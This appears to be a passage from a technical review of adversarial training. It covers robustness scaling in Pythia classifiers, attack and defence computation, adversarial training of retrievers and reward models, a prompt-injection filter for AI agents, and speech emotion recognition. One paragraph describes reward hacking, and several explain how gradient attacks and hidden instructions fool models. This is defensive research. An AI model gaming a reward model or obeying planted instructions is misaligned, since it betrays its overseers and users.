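From the fifth round, the pool holds more texts than a round can use. Howe and colleagues rank the texts by how recent they are and by how high their loss is, then average the two rankings. A text ranked 140 places below another is half as likely to be drawn. Training therefore concentrates on attacks that still work, but older ones stay in the pool and can be drawn again.

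The attack also grows stronger, from 8 search steps in the first rounds to 64 in the last, because a fixed attack soon stops finding errors. The smallest model gets 60 rounds and the largest gets five, to keep the total computation similar across sizes. By the end, the smallest model's pool contains 12,000 attacked texts and the largest model's contains 1,000.

### Clean accuracy

Clean accuracy usually stayed level or rose during adversarial training, even though most rounds contained only 20% clean text. One likely reason is that an attacked email contains the whole original email plus about ten extra tokens, so the classifier also learns the ordinary task from it. Training on text with replaced words carries a greater risk of wrong labels.

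This is weak evidence of regularisation, though. There was almost no room to improve on Spam and PasswordMatch. Howe and colleagues show the results only as curves and do not compare them with results from the same number of extra rounds on clean text alone, which might have raised accuracy just as much.

The evidence that accuracy did not fall is stronger. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed their published data under preregistered rules. In all 16 Spam runs, covering eight Pythia sizes, the gradient attack's success rate fell to 10% or less while clean accuracy stayed within two points of its starting value.

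*Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) reports that adversarial training reduced the clean accuracy of five language models by roughly 1% to 2% and lengthened training by 25% to 40%. It improved protection most against word-level attacks and paraphrases, but attacks on diacritics remained difficult for most of the models.

### Larger models need fewer examples but more computation

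Making a model larger does not by itself reliably protect it from attack. With ordinary training, the gradient attack succeeded on almost 100% of IMDB reviews against the smallest Pythia model and on less than 20% against the largest. On Spam, however, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million, and on WordLength size made no clear difference.

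Adversarial training helped at every model size. On several tasks, the attack success rate dropped from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and to below 5% with more rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation in total because each round takes more computation in a larger model.

Canale quantified this for Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion weights. On Spam, the computation needed to reduce the attack success rate to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of weights (95% interval for the exponent, 0.42 to 0.78). The number of training examples needed fell as N^−0.42. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times the computation but only 38% as many examples. On the other three tasks in the reanalysis, the exponent for computation was between 0.35 and 0.49.

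Pretraining computation grows in direct proportion to N in this family, so the defence needs less computation relative to pretraining as models get larger. It took about 0.3% of pretraining computation at the smallest size Canale studied and 0.03% at the largest.

The true exponent may be higher, because the training schedule changed with model size. Small models had more rounds, and the stronger attacks came later in their training, which may have inflated their costs. Only the four smallest models shared a schedule. They give an exponent of 0.25, but the interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether the true exponent is higher.

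### Protection against other attacks

At every model size, training on the gradient attack also protected classifiers against a version of it with twice as many search steps and against the weaker attack that uses only a classifier's outputs.

Training on random tokens was much less useful. It reduced the gradient attack's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models can benefit from just seeing unexpected endings, while larger ones need harder examples. In the runs that Canale reanalysed, no model trained on random tokens reached the 10% target against the gradient attack. The attack's lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%. Random noise had also been a poor substitute for adversarial examples on handwritten digits.

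Protection also depended on where the attack inserted the string. All the models had trained on text with the string at the end. When the attack inserted it nine-tenths of the way through, large Pythia models kept most of their protection on Spam, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, although Howe and colleagues ran this compute-intensive test with only one random seed. The classifiers may have learned partly to give less weight to the last few tokens, which helps only against attacks that put the string there.

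### When attacker and defender both double their computation

More computation helps both sides. To compare them, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against a model that has had a given amount of adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the results for each model size lie close to a straight line, which corresponds to:

A = c × Dˢ

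A is the attacker's computation per text, D is the computation spent on adversarial training, and s is the slope of the line. The constant c sets the line's height and depends on the model's size.

The slope was below 1 for every size studied. Suppose that s = 0.5 and an attacker has 100 units of computation, just enough to succeed on 2% of texts. If the defender doubles D, the attacker needs 100 × √2, or 141 units, to keep that success rate. An attacker who has also doubled has 200 units, so the success rate rises above 2%. The defender would have to quadruple D to make the attacker need 200. After ten doublings on each side, the attacker has 1,024 times the original computation but needs only 32 times as much. With a slope of 1, equal doublings would leave the success rate unchanged.

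A slope below 1 describes how the computation used for attack and defence grows, not how much either needs. The defender also trains only once, while the attacker must spend computation on every text. On Spam, adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining computation cut the success rate of one attack from 50% to under 10%. That attack used 0.0001% of pretraining computation on each email, so the whole defence took about as much computation as attacking ten emails.

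Larger models had higher lines, meaning a larger c. Howe and colleagues forecast that if this trend continues, sufficiently large adversarially trained models could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. The slope could stay below 1 at every size, in which case the defender's advantage would have to come from moving to ever larger models.

That forecast extrapolates a long way from one family of models and a few tasks. The slopes were also worse for the defender when the attacker switched to a different attack or position. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It compares Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion weights and finds that attacking the larger ones takes more resources, but that they aren't correspondingly more robust. None of these models was a classifier trained on a pool of attacked text, so the result doesn't test the forecast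 directly.

### Retrievers, rerankers and reward models

Many language models give a text a score instead of a class. A retriever finds passages that may answer a search query, a reranker puts them in order, and a reward model scores a chatbot's responses, usually to guide the chatbot's training. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied all three in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They trained the models much like classifiers, using a cross-entropy loss to teach them to pick the relevant passage out of eight or the better response out of two.

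They compared several kinds of altered text as training signals:

- a one-step perturbation of the token embeddings, with the ordinary loss on clean and perturbed inputs added together
- token swaps chosen with the gradient
- simple edits, such as misspelt, repeated or reordered words
- inserted text, either an unrelated sentence or the search query itself
- paraphrases written by a language model.

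For token swaps, simple edits and inserted sentences, the extra loss compares the score s(x′) of the altered text with the score s(x) of the original:

w × max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

If the score rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the penalty is 0.25w. If it falls to 1.5, there is no penalty. Like virtual adversarial training, this penalty compares the model's output with its own output on the clean text, but it penalises only increases, because an attacker gains nothing by making an irrelevant passage look less relevant.

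Tamber and colleagues tested the models by editing irrelevant passages until one ranked first, or editing rejected responses until they outscored the preferred one, for up to 512 steps. They also inserted unrelated sentences into good texts and counted how often the score went up. Each cell of the table gives results for the retriever, the reranker and the reward model, in that order, at medium training strength. Task performance is ranking quality or accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, out of 100. The combined method leaves out paraphrases, which gave little protection.

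| Training signal | Average steps needed with token swaps | Success of inserted sentences | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 / 62 / 94 | 31.2% / 21.1% / 2.33% | 57.0 / 61.5 / 63.3 |
| Embedding perturbation | 17 / 76 / 123 | 28.2% / 20.1% / 1.99% | 58.1 / 62.2 / 63.3 |
| Token swaps | 18 / 178 / 258 | 30.2% / 21.8% / 2.04% | 56.8 / 61.5 / 63.2 |
| Simple edits | 20 / 106 / 176 | 29.5% / 23.0% / 1.79% | 57.4 / 62.1 / 63.0 |
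| Inserted text | 16 / 52 / 142 | 10.2% / 0.20% / 0.03% | 57.0 / 61.9 / 63.4 |
| Combined | 24 / 151 / 272 | 10.4% / 0.32% / 0.03% | 57.7 / 62.4 / 62.9 |

Training on one attack that edits existing words protected well against others of that kind. Training on simple edits, which need no gradient, made all three models harder to fool with token swaps. However, training on swaps or edits barely reduced the success of inserted sentences, and slightly increased it in the reranker. Training on inserted text nearly eliminated those failures in the reranker but made it slightly easier to fool with token swaps. In the reward model, by contrast, the same training also made token swaps considerably harder.

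Embedding perturbation was the best single method for ordinary retrieval and did nearly as well as any for reranking, but it protected less against swaps than training on actual swaps did. The word-substitution tests had shown a similar mismatch between regularisation and defence. The gains in task performance are about one point or less, and Tamber and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs. They also report lower loss on held-out clean data, but this is weaker evidence because they chose the training strengths partly to lower that loss.

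The combined method gave the broadest protection and improved ordinary performance for the retriever and reranker, but not for the reward model in the table. A specialised method sometimes did better against the attack it targeted, as token-swap training did in the reranker.

None of these models is hard to fool if the attacker can search for long enough. Training on simple edits at full strength appeared to cut one attack's success rate against the retriever from 72.2% to 9.3%, but a longer and wider search raised those rates to 99.7% and 78.0%. Larger models were not reliably harder to fool either. Among three published reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, the middle one generally took the most edits to fool, and the largest was the most easily misled by inserted sentences.

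A reward model can also be exploited without a human attacker, because a chatbot trained to earn high scores may find responses that score well without being good. This failure is called reward hacking. Tamber and colleagues trained two versions of an 8-billion-weight chatbot, the first with an ordinary reward model and the second with one that had received the combined training. A language-model judge preferred the second chatbot's answers in about 46% of comparisons and the first's in 40% to 43%, depending on a training setting, with the rest tied. The second chatbot also drifted less from its starting point. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate detector on responses from a model that searches for such exploits. A detector trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others.

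### Changing the share of adversarial examples

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) varied the proportion of adversarial text in the training mixture in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*. Their classifier protects AI agents from instructions that an attacker may have hidden in the web pages and emails they read. It labels each sentence as benign or malicious and removes the malicious ones before the agent sees the text.

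A fixed language model turns the sentence, the user's request and the surrounding text into a vector of 2,048 numbers, and a small neural network classifies the vector. Adversarial training changes only the small network. It uses the same mixed objective as on handwritten digits, except that α now weights the adversarial examples instead of the clean ones.

One version makes its adversarial examples by perturbing the vectors of malicious sentences with a one-step attack. The other uses paraphrases of those sentences that a language model wrote in advance.

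The table shows results on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. "Tasks" is the share of user requests the agent completes when there is no attack. "Attacks" is the share of attacks that succeed when another language model keeps rewriting the hidden instruction in response to the defence.

| α | Tasks, perturbed vectors | Attacks, perturbed vectors | Tasks, paraphrases | Attacks, paraphrases |
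|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 57.6% | 8.0% |
| 0.001 | 58.3% | 7.6% | 58.8% | 8.1% |
| 0.005 | 57.7% | 6.6% | 57.1% | 6.6% |
| 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 50.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 41.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 44.0% | 1.9% | 24.6% | 0.0% |

An α of only 0.01 halved the attacks' success but lowered the agent's task completion by seven or eight points. The adversarial examples are all malicious, so a larger α probably makes the classifier more likely to remove harmless sentences that the agent needs.

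The two kinds of adversarial example gave similar results up to an α of 0.01, although the perturbed vectors need not match any real sentence. Embedding perturbations did better here than in most tests against word substitution. The perturbations could move a vector by up to about a quarter of its length, compared with about 2% in the 2016 film-review classifier. They also acted on a vector for the whole sentence, and a paraphrase affects the small network only by changing that vector.

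On AgentDyn, a harder set of tasks, the trade-off was much worse. With either method, completed tasks fell from 36.7% at α = 0 to about 27% at α = 0.001, and attacks succeeded slightly more often. Such a tiny share of adversarial examples seems unlikely to have caused this. The extra training may be responsible, because the network with α = 0 had no further training, while all the others had three more passes without dropout. Liu and colleagues do not report a network that had those passes on the original examples alone.

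## Emotion from acoustic features: smoothing a small classifier

Speech emotion recognition (SER) has few labelled examples and uses networks large enough to overfit them, the same problem that first made adversarial training attractive as a regulariser. Sahu, Gupta and colleagues (2018) trained a small emotion classifier with adversarial training (AT) and virtual adversarial training (VAT) in *Smoothing Model Predictions Using Adversarial Training Procedures for Speech Based Emotion Recognition*. They measured its accuracy on new speakers and new datasets but ran no attack, so their results concern generalisation, not adversarial robustness.

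### From a recording to 1,582 numbers

The data came from IEMOCAP, in which ten actors talk in pairs over five sessions, with a different pair in each. Sahu and colleagues kept 4,490 utterances on which at least two of three annotators agreed: 1,708 neutral, 1,103 angry, 1,084 sad and 595 happy. They trained on four sessions (about 3,600 utterances), tested on the fifth, and repeated this for every session, so the test speakers were always new to the classifier.

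The openSMILE toolkit turned each utterance into a vector of 1,582 features. Schuller, Steidl and colleagues (2010) describe the set in *The INTERSPEECH 2010 Paralinguistic Challenge*, a competition to recognise speakers' age, gender and level of interest. The toolkit builds the vector in four steps:

1. It measures 38 properties of the sound 100 times a second, including loudness, pitch, irregularities in the voice and the energy in different frequency bands.
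2. It adds the rate of change of each property, which gives 76 series of numbers.
3. It summarises each series with 21 statistics, such as the mean, the standard deviation and the quartiles. This gives 1,596 features.
4. It discards 16 features that carry no information, such as the minimum pitch, which is always zero. It then adds two more, the length of the utterance and the number of times a pitched sound begins.

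Utterances of any length therefore produce vectors of the same size, which a simple network can classify, but most of the information about the order of events is lost.

The network had three hidden layers of 128 units and one output for each emotion, giving about 236,000 weights, or 66 for every training utterance. With so many weights and features, a network can easily fit combinations of features that separate the training utterances by chance. More labels would help but are expensive, so a smoothness penalty is an attractive way to make better use of the existing ones.

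### The two losses

For AT, Sahu and colleagues minimised the average of this loss over the training utterances:

J(x) + α J(x + r_adv)

As in the text classifiers, r_adv is the gradient of the loss rescaled to length ε.

For VAT, they replaced the second term with α times the difference between the outputs for x and x + r_vadv, and found the perturbation by power iteration. They measured this difference with cross-entropy, but KL divergence gave similar results. This is expected if training holds the virtual label fixed, since the two measures then differ only by a constant.

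The best settings were an α of 2 and an ε of 0.5. Perturbed utterances therefore counted twice as much as clean ones, whereas the original work on handwritten digits weighted them equally. If every feature has a variance of 1, a typical feature vector has a length of about 40, so this ε is just over 1% of that length.

VAT can also use unlabelled recordings, but Sahu and colleagues did not have large amounts of them and computed the VAT penalty only on the labelled utterances. Their experiment therefore does not test VAT's main advantage over AT.

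### Accuracy on new speakers

Unweighted accuracy was 53.47% for the baseline, 58.00% with AT and 56.54% with VAT. Chance would give 25%.

Accuracy peaked at an ε of 0.5 and fell at larger values, where the penalty smoothed the output too much. AT did better than VAT at small values of ε and worse at large ones. This is probably because AT trains the classifier to predict the original label at the perturbed point, even if the features there no longer fit that emotion, while VAT only trains it to give the same probabilities as before the perturbation. Changing α made little difference to AT, but larger values made VAT less accurate.

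The results for one of the five test sessions show where the gain came from. The first four columns of figures give the share of each emotion's utterances that the classifier got right.

| Training | Happy | Neutral | Sad | Angry | Mean of all four | Mean without "happy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.00% | 36.19% | 93.81% | 80.78% | 52.70% | 70.26% |
| AT | 33.33% | 33.59% | 92.78% | 80.34% | 60.01% | 68.90% |
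| VAT | 25.92% | 39.06% | 92.27% | 79.48% | 59.18% | 70.27% |

The baseline recognised no happy utterances. AT recognised a third of them and VAT a quarter, which accounts for the whole improvement. The mean recognition rate for the other three emotions fell slightly with AT and stayed the same with VAT.

Unweighted accuracy magnifies a change of this kind. Happy utterances are 13% of the data but determine a quarter of the score, so one more correct happy utterance adds nearly three times as much as one more correct neutral one. If this session had the same mix of emotions as the whole dataset, plain accuracy would be about 56% for the baseline, 59% with AT and 60% with VAT. The gains would be smaller, and VAT would score higher than AT.

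AT and VAT also gained more on this session than they did overall (7.3 points compared with 4.5 for AT, and 6.5 compared with 3.1 for VAT). Sahu and colleagues do not give the class results for the other four sessions.

Happiness is hard to recognise from acoustic features even without the imbalance. In the dissertation *Towards Building Generalizable Speech Emotion Recognition Models*, Sahu (2019) trained networks on speech to distinguish high from low intensity and pleasant from unpleasant emotion. They were right about 85% of the time on intensity but only 63% on pleasantness. Happiness and anger can be equally intense, so a classifier has to rely on pleasantness to separate them.

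### Would class weighting have done as much?

A simpler way to help a rare class is to weight the loss on each utterance more heavily for rarer emotions. Giving all four emotions an equal share of the loss would require a weight of 1.89 for happy utterances and 0.66 for neutral ones. This adds almost no computation, but Sahu and colleagues do not report trying it.

Whether class weighting would have worked depends on why the baseline failed. The network may have memorised the happy training utterances but fitted such a small region around each that no happy test utterance fell inside one. Smoothing would then help by widening the regions, and class weighting might do little. Alternatively, the network may never have learned to recognise happiness, because ignoring 13% of the data adds little to the training loss. Class weighting would then be the obvious fix. The baseline's accuracy on its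 happy training utterances would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports only test results.

A third possibility is that the baseline needed more training. Adding a second loss with a weight of 2 can make each update larger, so the networks with AT and VAT may have learned faster. However, α hardly affected AT, which counts against this explanation.

The dissertation comes closer to testing the effect of class imbalance. Sahu merged IEMOCAP's "excited" utterances into the "happy" class to balance the data, then repeated the experiment. The merge raised the number of happy utterances from 595 to 1,636 and the total to 5,531. The table compares unweighted accuracy before and after the merge.

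| Training | 595 happy utterances | 1,636 happy utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 53.47% | 58.15% |
| AT | 58.00% | 59.54% |
| VAT | 56.54% | 58.17% |
| L1 penalty on the weights | not reported | 59.02% |
| L2 penalty on the weights | not reported | 59.21% |
| Graph-based smoothing | not reported | 58.35% |
| L2 penalty and AT together | not reported | 60.33% |

With more balanced classes, AT's gain shrank from 4.5 points to 1.4, and VAT's gain almost disappeared. Most of the original improvement therefore probably depended on the shortage of happy utterances. However, Sahu also halved the width of the hidden layers to 64 units, which may explain part of the drop, since a smaller network may need less regularisation.

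An L2 penalty (weight decay) did nearly as well as AT, and the two together did best. Graph-based smoothing penalises differences between the network's outputs for an utterance and for its two nearest neighbours in the data. Like VAT, it doesn't use the labels and barely improved results. Sahu suggests that such methods need more than the seven hours of speech available here.

Sahu also tried random perturbations, which helped less than adversarial ones at small values of ε. At large values, every kind of perturbation left the network worse than the baseline, though random ones did less damage than adversarial ones. Both results are consistent with random changes having a weak effect in high dimensions.

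#### Settings chosen on the test sessions

The dissertation states that the cross-validation was also used to choose the hyperparameters. The 2018 paper appears to have done the same, because it plots accuracy on the held-out sessions for different values of ε and α and reports the best point. AT and VAT therefore each had two settings tuned on the same utterances used to measure their accuracy, while the baseline had neither setting. This makes their gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new data. Choosing ε on one of the four training sessions in each round would have avoided this.

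Neither work reports how much accuracy varies between training runs. AT's lead over the L2 penalty is 0.33 points, or roughly 18 of 5,531 utterances, which is too small to establish that AT is better.

### Training on one dataset and testing on others

A fairer test is to train on all of IEMOCAP and classify recordings from elsewhere, which played no part in the published tuning curves. Sahu and colleagues used three other datasets in 2018:

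- SAVEE has four British men reading sentences. They used 300 utterances.
- EMA has three Americans reading sentences, with 680 utterances.
- The LDC emotional prosody dataset has actors reading dates and numbers. They used 714 utterances.

The dissertation repeated these tests with the more balanced training set and added MSP-IMPROV, which has 7,798 utterances from conversations between actors. The table gives unweighted accuracy.

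| Test data | Baseline, 2018 | AT, 2018 | VAT, 2018 | Baseline, 2019 | L2, 2019 | AT, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVEE | 42.50% | 46.25% | 46.04% | 47.29% | 52.29% | 53.13% |
| EMA | 58.91% | 61.65% | 60.75% | 57.77% | 58.32% | 64.51% |
| LDC | 37.91% | 43.18% | 42.29% | 43.66% | 43.28% | 45.64% |
| MSP-IMPROV | not reported | not reported | not reported | 43.43% | 43.57% | 45.22% |

Both methods beat the baseline on every dataset in 2018, but most of the improvement again came from "happy" utterances. Sahu and colleagues report that accuracy on these rose by 15 to 25 points, which alone would add 3.75 to 6.25 points to unweighted accuracy. AT gained only 2.74 points on EMA, so its accuracy on the other emotions in that dataset must have fallen.

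Both years used the same test utterances, which allows a more direct comparison. On SAVEE and LDC, the 2019 baseline slightly outperformed the 2018 network with adversarial training. Adding the excited utterances and shrinking the network therefore helped as much as adversarial training had. On EMA, these changes did not help.

However, class imbalance cannot explain all of AT's gain. AT still improved on the 2019 baseline by 1.8 to 6.7 points, even though happy utterances were by then the second-largest class. Weight decay achieved most of that gain on SAVEE but very little of it on the other three datasets. These results are the best evidence in either work that AT makes an emotion classifier generalise better. The largest gain, on EMA, comes from only three speakers, and the 1.8 points on the much larger MSP-IMPROV may be more representative.

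Accuracy on new datasets remained low, even though Sahu and colleagues rescaled each test dataset by its own means and variances, which removes some differences in microphones and recording levels. The tests were easier than real use in this respect, because a deployed system that processes one utterance at a time would not have these statistics in advance.

### VAT for emotion scores

Some SER systems estimate scores instead of choosing a class. The usual scores are valence (how pleasant the emotion is), activation (how intense it is) and dominance (how much in control the speaker seems). Kuwahara, Orihara and colleagues (2020) applied VAT to this task in *Model Smoothing using Virtual Adversarial Training for Speech Emotion Estimation using Spontaneity*.

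VAT compares probability distributions, but a network that estimates a score outputs a single number f(x). Kuwahara and colleagues treated that number as the mean of a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The KL divergence then reduces to half the squared change in the score:

D(r) = ½ (f(x) − f(x + r))²

If a perturbation moves an estimate from 3.0 to 3.4, the divergence is 0.08. With a single output, D curves only in the direction of the gradient of f, so one power iteration is enough to find that direction. For a small ε, the penalty is ½ε² times the squared length of the gradient.

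Their network took 384 openSMILE features and had two hidden layers of 1,200 and 600 units. They tuned the penalty on IEMOCAP, first its weight and then ε, and chose 1.5 for both. The training and test utterances in this step came from the same speakers. They then tested the network on 4,840 Japanese utterances, converting the scores to IEMOCAP's scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the mean absolute error.

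| Score | Without VAT | With VAT |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.7011 | 0.6964 |
| Activation | 0.6631 | 0.6633 |
| Dominance | 0.7243 | 0.7180 |

VAT reduced the error by less than 1% for valence and dominance and did not reduce it for activation. Kuwahara and colleagues conclude that VAT makes the network more robust to the change of language. The inequality signs in their p-values for valence and dominance ("p>0.0005" and "p>0.001") appear to be reversed. Even if both differences are statistically significant, they are too small to matter much in practice. Training separate networks for improvised and scripted speech, which they also tried, reduced the valence error on IEMOCAP by more, from 0.761 to 0.749.

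The errors are hard to interpret. The valence error was lower on Japanese speech (0.696) than on English speech from familiar speakers (0.726), but the network is unlikely to recognise valence better in Japanese. The Japanese scores may simply lie closer to the middle of the scale, where a network that always predicted a middling score would also have a low error. A correlation between estimated and true scores would reveal such a network, but the paper does not report one.

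Kuwahara and colleagues call VAT a semi-supervised method, which it can be, but they used no unlabelled speech either. They say they had no access to a large unlabelled dataset.

They used all 10,039 utterances in IEMOCAP, along with the scores for each. More than half fell outside the four classes that Sahu and colleagues used in 2018, so those could have served as unlabelled data for VAT. This might not have helped, because many express other emotions, and Oliver and colleagues had found that unlabelled data from other classes can make a classifier worse.

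### Using unlabelled speech

Other researchers did combine VAT with unlabelled audio. *Sound event detection using weakly-labeled semi-supervised data* (2018) applied it to log-Mel spectrograms, using only unlabelled clips from the same domain as the labelled ones because of the risk of mismatched classes in other domains. *Cosine-Distance Virtual Adversarial Training for Semi-Supervised Speaker-Discriminative Acoustic Embeddings* (2020) adapted VAT to representations that distinguish speakers.

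*Robust Semisupervised Generative Adversarial Networks For Speech Emotion Recognition Via Distribution Smoothness* (2020) added AT and VAT to a generative adversarial network (GAN). The network that separates real from artificial samples also classifies the emotion of the real ones, so it can learn from both labelled and unlabelled speech. In tests on four datasets, the versions with AT and VAT were more robust to mismatched unlabelled speech than the same GAN without them. This is more direct evidence about semi-supervised VAT than the experiments of Sahu and Kuwahara, although the GAN also contributes to the results.

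Ladder networks were an alternative to smoothing at the time, and they need no adversarial search. *Semi-Supervised Speech Emotion Recognition with Ladder Networks* (2019) used them to estimate emotion scores, with about ten times as much unlabelled as labelled speech.

#### Pretrained speech models

Models pretrained on unlabelled speech, such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, now do much of what smoothness penalties used to do in SER. *SISER* (2026) cites evidence that wav2vec 2.0 features work better than hand-crafted acoustic ones when labels are scarce.

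Most recent methods that add unlabelled speech during fine-tuning do not use a worst-case perturbation. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) chooses pseudo-labels by combining evidence from the sound and the words. *Leveraging Unlabeled Audio-Visual Data in Speech Emotion Recognition using Knowledge Distillation* (2025) fine-tunes HuBERT on labelled speech and uses it as one of the teachers for a smaller network. In speech recognition, *Align-Consistency* (2026) takes a pseudo-label from the clean recording and trains the model to give consistent outputs for two randomly altered copies. This resembles VAT, but with random changes instead of an adversarial one.

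In *End-to-end Acoustic-linguistic Emotion and Intent Recognition Enhanced by Semi-supervised Learning* (2025), Ren, Rammohan and colleagues tested this kind of consistency training on emotion recognition. They fine-tuned HuBERT on dialogue from comedies, family dramas and similar material to recognise seven emotions and eight kinds of intent, such as agreeing or questioning. They had 3,610 labelled utterances, 449 of them in the test set, and 46,542 unlabelled ones.

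The simpler method, fix-match, uses the model's predictions on a mildly altered utterance as pseudo-labels if the predicted emotion and intent each have a probability above 95%. It then trains the model to make the same predictions when random noise covers the whole utterance. A second method, full-match, also learns from less confident predictions by lowering the probabilities of unlikely classes. The mild alterations were reversing a short segment, silencing part of the utterance and shifting its pitch.

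The results for speech were mixed. The F1 score for emotion, which combines precision and recall, was 0.292 with labelled data alone. Only six of the 12 semi-supervised versions beat it, and the best reached 0.317. The version with the highest validation score, which is the one usually chosen, scored 0.280 on the test set, below the baseline. On transcripts of the same utterances, all 12 versions beat a baseline of 0.268, and the best reached 0.338.

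Ren and colleagues also report a gain of 12.3 points over the speech baseline on a measure that combines emotion and intent. That figure comes from a system that merges the speech and transcript models, so it does not measure the benefit of the unlabelled speech alone.

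## Emotion recognition trained on mixtures with background noise as the attack

Sahu and Kuwahara perturbed feature vectors, which cannot be played as audio to an emotion recogniser. Latif, Rana and Qadir (2018), in *Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition*, altered the recordings instead. They argued that gradient attacks are hard to apply to SER because it is difficult to differentiate through the preprocessing step that computes the acoustic features. They therefore added ordinary background noise, which needs no gradient, and called this the first black-box attack on an emotion recogniser. As a defence, they trained the classifier on mixtures of clean and noisy recordings, citing Szegedy and colleagues' remark that such mixtures help somewhat with regularisation.

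### Noise matched to each recording

The noise came from DEMAND, a collection of recordings of real places, and included a café, a meeting and a station. Every utterance already contains some background noise, for example from the microphone. Latif and colleagues estimated this existing noise and rescaled the café, meeting or station noise to have the same mean and variance. The attacked recording is then:

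x′ = x + εδ

Here x is the original utterance, δ is the matched noise, and ε ranges from 0.1 to 2. Because ε multiplies the noise instead of limiting the length of a perturbation, its values can't be compared with those in earlier experiments.

At an ε of 1, the added noise is as strong as the existing noise, so the total noise power doubles. At an ε of 2, the added noise has four times the power of the existing noise, so the total is five times what it was. If the speech in a recording were originally 1,000 times as powerful as the noise, a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 30 decibels (dB), it would then be only 200 times as powerful, or 23 dB. Latif and colleagues do not report SNRs, so their noise levels are hard to compare with those in later experiments.

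To check that the noise was hard to hear, they asked five adults to tell 200 attacked recordings from the originals. The listeners could not distinguish 96% of the IEMOCAP recordings and 91% of those from FAU-AIBO, the other dataset. The attack succeeded on 72% and 79% of them respectively. The recordings covered several values of ε, but the paper does not give results for each. Listeners may have noticed the noise more often at an ε of 2, where it did the most damage.

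The test also measured only whether people could hear a difference, not whether the emotion sounded the same. A much larger study supports the assumption that the emotion did sound the same. In *Best Practices for Noise-Based Augmentation to Improve the Performance of Emotion Recognition*, Jaiswal and Mower Provost (2021) made ten altered versions of each of 900 IEMOCAP recordings and had three people compare each version with the original. Background sounds such as rain, coughing and creaking doors rarely changed the perceived emotion, even when loud, but added laughter changed it in about one case in six. Café, meeting and station noise therefore probably left most of the labels correct.

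### A two-class task and a weak baseline

FAU-AIBO contains about nine hours of German children talking to Sony's pet robot Aibo. *Convolutional RNN* (2016) reports an official split of 9,959 training examples from 26 children and 8,257 test examples from 25 others. Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025) state in *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* that the two groups come from different schools. For IEMOCAP, Latif and colleagues trained on four sessions and tested on the fifth.

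They merged the emotions into two classes, positive and negative. For IEMOCAP, happiness, excitement and neutral speech were positive, and anger and sadness negative. For FAU-AIBO, neutral, joyful and "motherese" speech (the affectionate tone people use with babies) were positive, and angry, touchy, reprimanding and emphatic speech negative.

The classifier had two LSTM layers and a dense layer, and took the eGeMAPS acoustic features as input. *Investigations on Audiovisual Emotion Recognition in Noisy Conditions* (Neumann and Vu, 2021) describes eGeMAPS as 25 properties of the sound, such as frequency and energy, summarised in 88 numbers per utterance. Latif and colleagues may have used the 25 properties as they change over time, since an LSTM is designed to read a sequence, but they do not say.

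Unweighted accuracy on clean recordings was 68.35% for FAU-AIBO and 56.41% for IEMOCAP. Guessing between two classes gives 50%, so the IEMOCAP classifier had learned little. The small network in Sahu's dissertation reached 58.15% on IEMOCAP with four classes, where guessing gives 25%. This comparison is rough because, as Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues point out, IEMOCAP has no agreed evaluation scheme.

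Even these figures may be too favourable. Latif and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.002 and halved it after every five passes through the data if performance on the test set had not improved. They stopped once the rate fell below 0.00001. The test recordings therefore influenced both the learning rate and the length of training. If the defended classifiers were trained by the same rule, the attacked recordings used to measure their robustness may also have influenced their training.

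### Errors worse than guessing

At an ε of 2, the error rose from 31.65% to 56.87% on FAU-AIBO and from 43.59% to 66.87% on IEMOCAP. Both of the higher error rates are worse than guessing, which is odd for noise that takes no account of the classifier. The error would be about 50% if the noise completely hid the emotion, and the unweighted error would also be 50% if the noise made the classifier put every recording in the same class.

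Neumann and Vu observed something close to this one-class failure. They trained a network on eGeMAPS features from clean speech and tested it on speech mixed with equally loud babble. It labelled most recordings happy, including almost all the angry ones. This is probably because background noise shifts certain features in the same direction in every recording. For example, it lowers the harmonics-to-noise ratio, one of the eGeMAPS features. This may also explain why quiet background noise did so much damage here, while random pixel noise had little effect on image classifiers.

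Putting every utterance in one of the two classes would give an unweighted error of 50%, so a collapse into one class does not explain an unweighted error of 66.87%. For that, the classifier must confuse the two classes more often than not. The paper may have switched to plain error rates, which can exceed 50% if the classifier puts everything in the rarer class. But labelling all of the usual 5,531 IEMOCAP utterances negative, the rarer class, would give a plain error of only 60.5%. The paper does not report results for each class, which could show whether the classifier collapsed.

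#### Is this an adversarial attack?

Latif and colleagues did not use gradients or the classifier's outputs to optimise the noise against the classifier, so the noise is not adversarial in the usual sense. The only selection they made was to report the highest error for each kind of noise. Their defence is therefore closer to ordinary noise-robust training, which prepares a classifier for expected recording conditions, than to training on the worst case.

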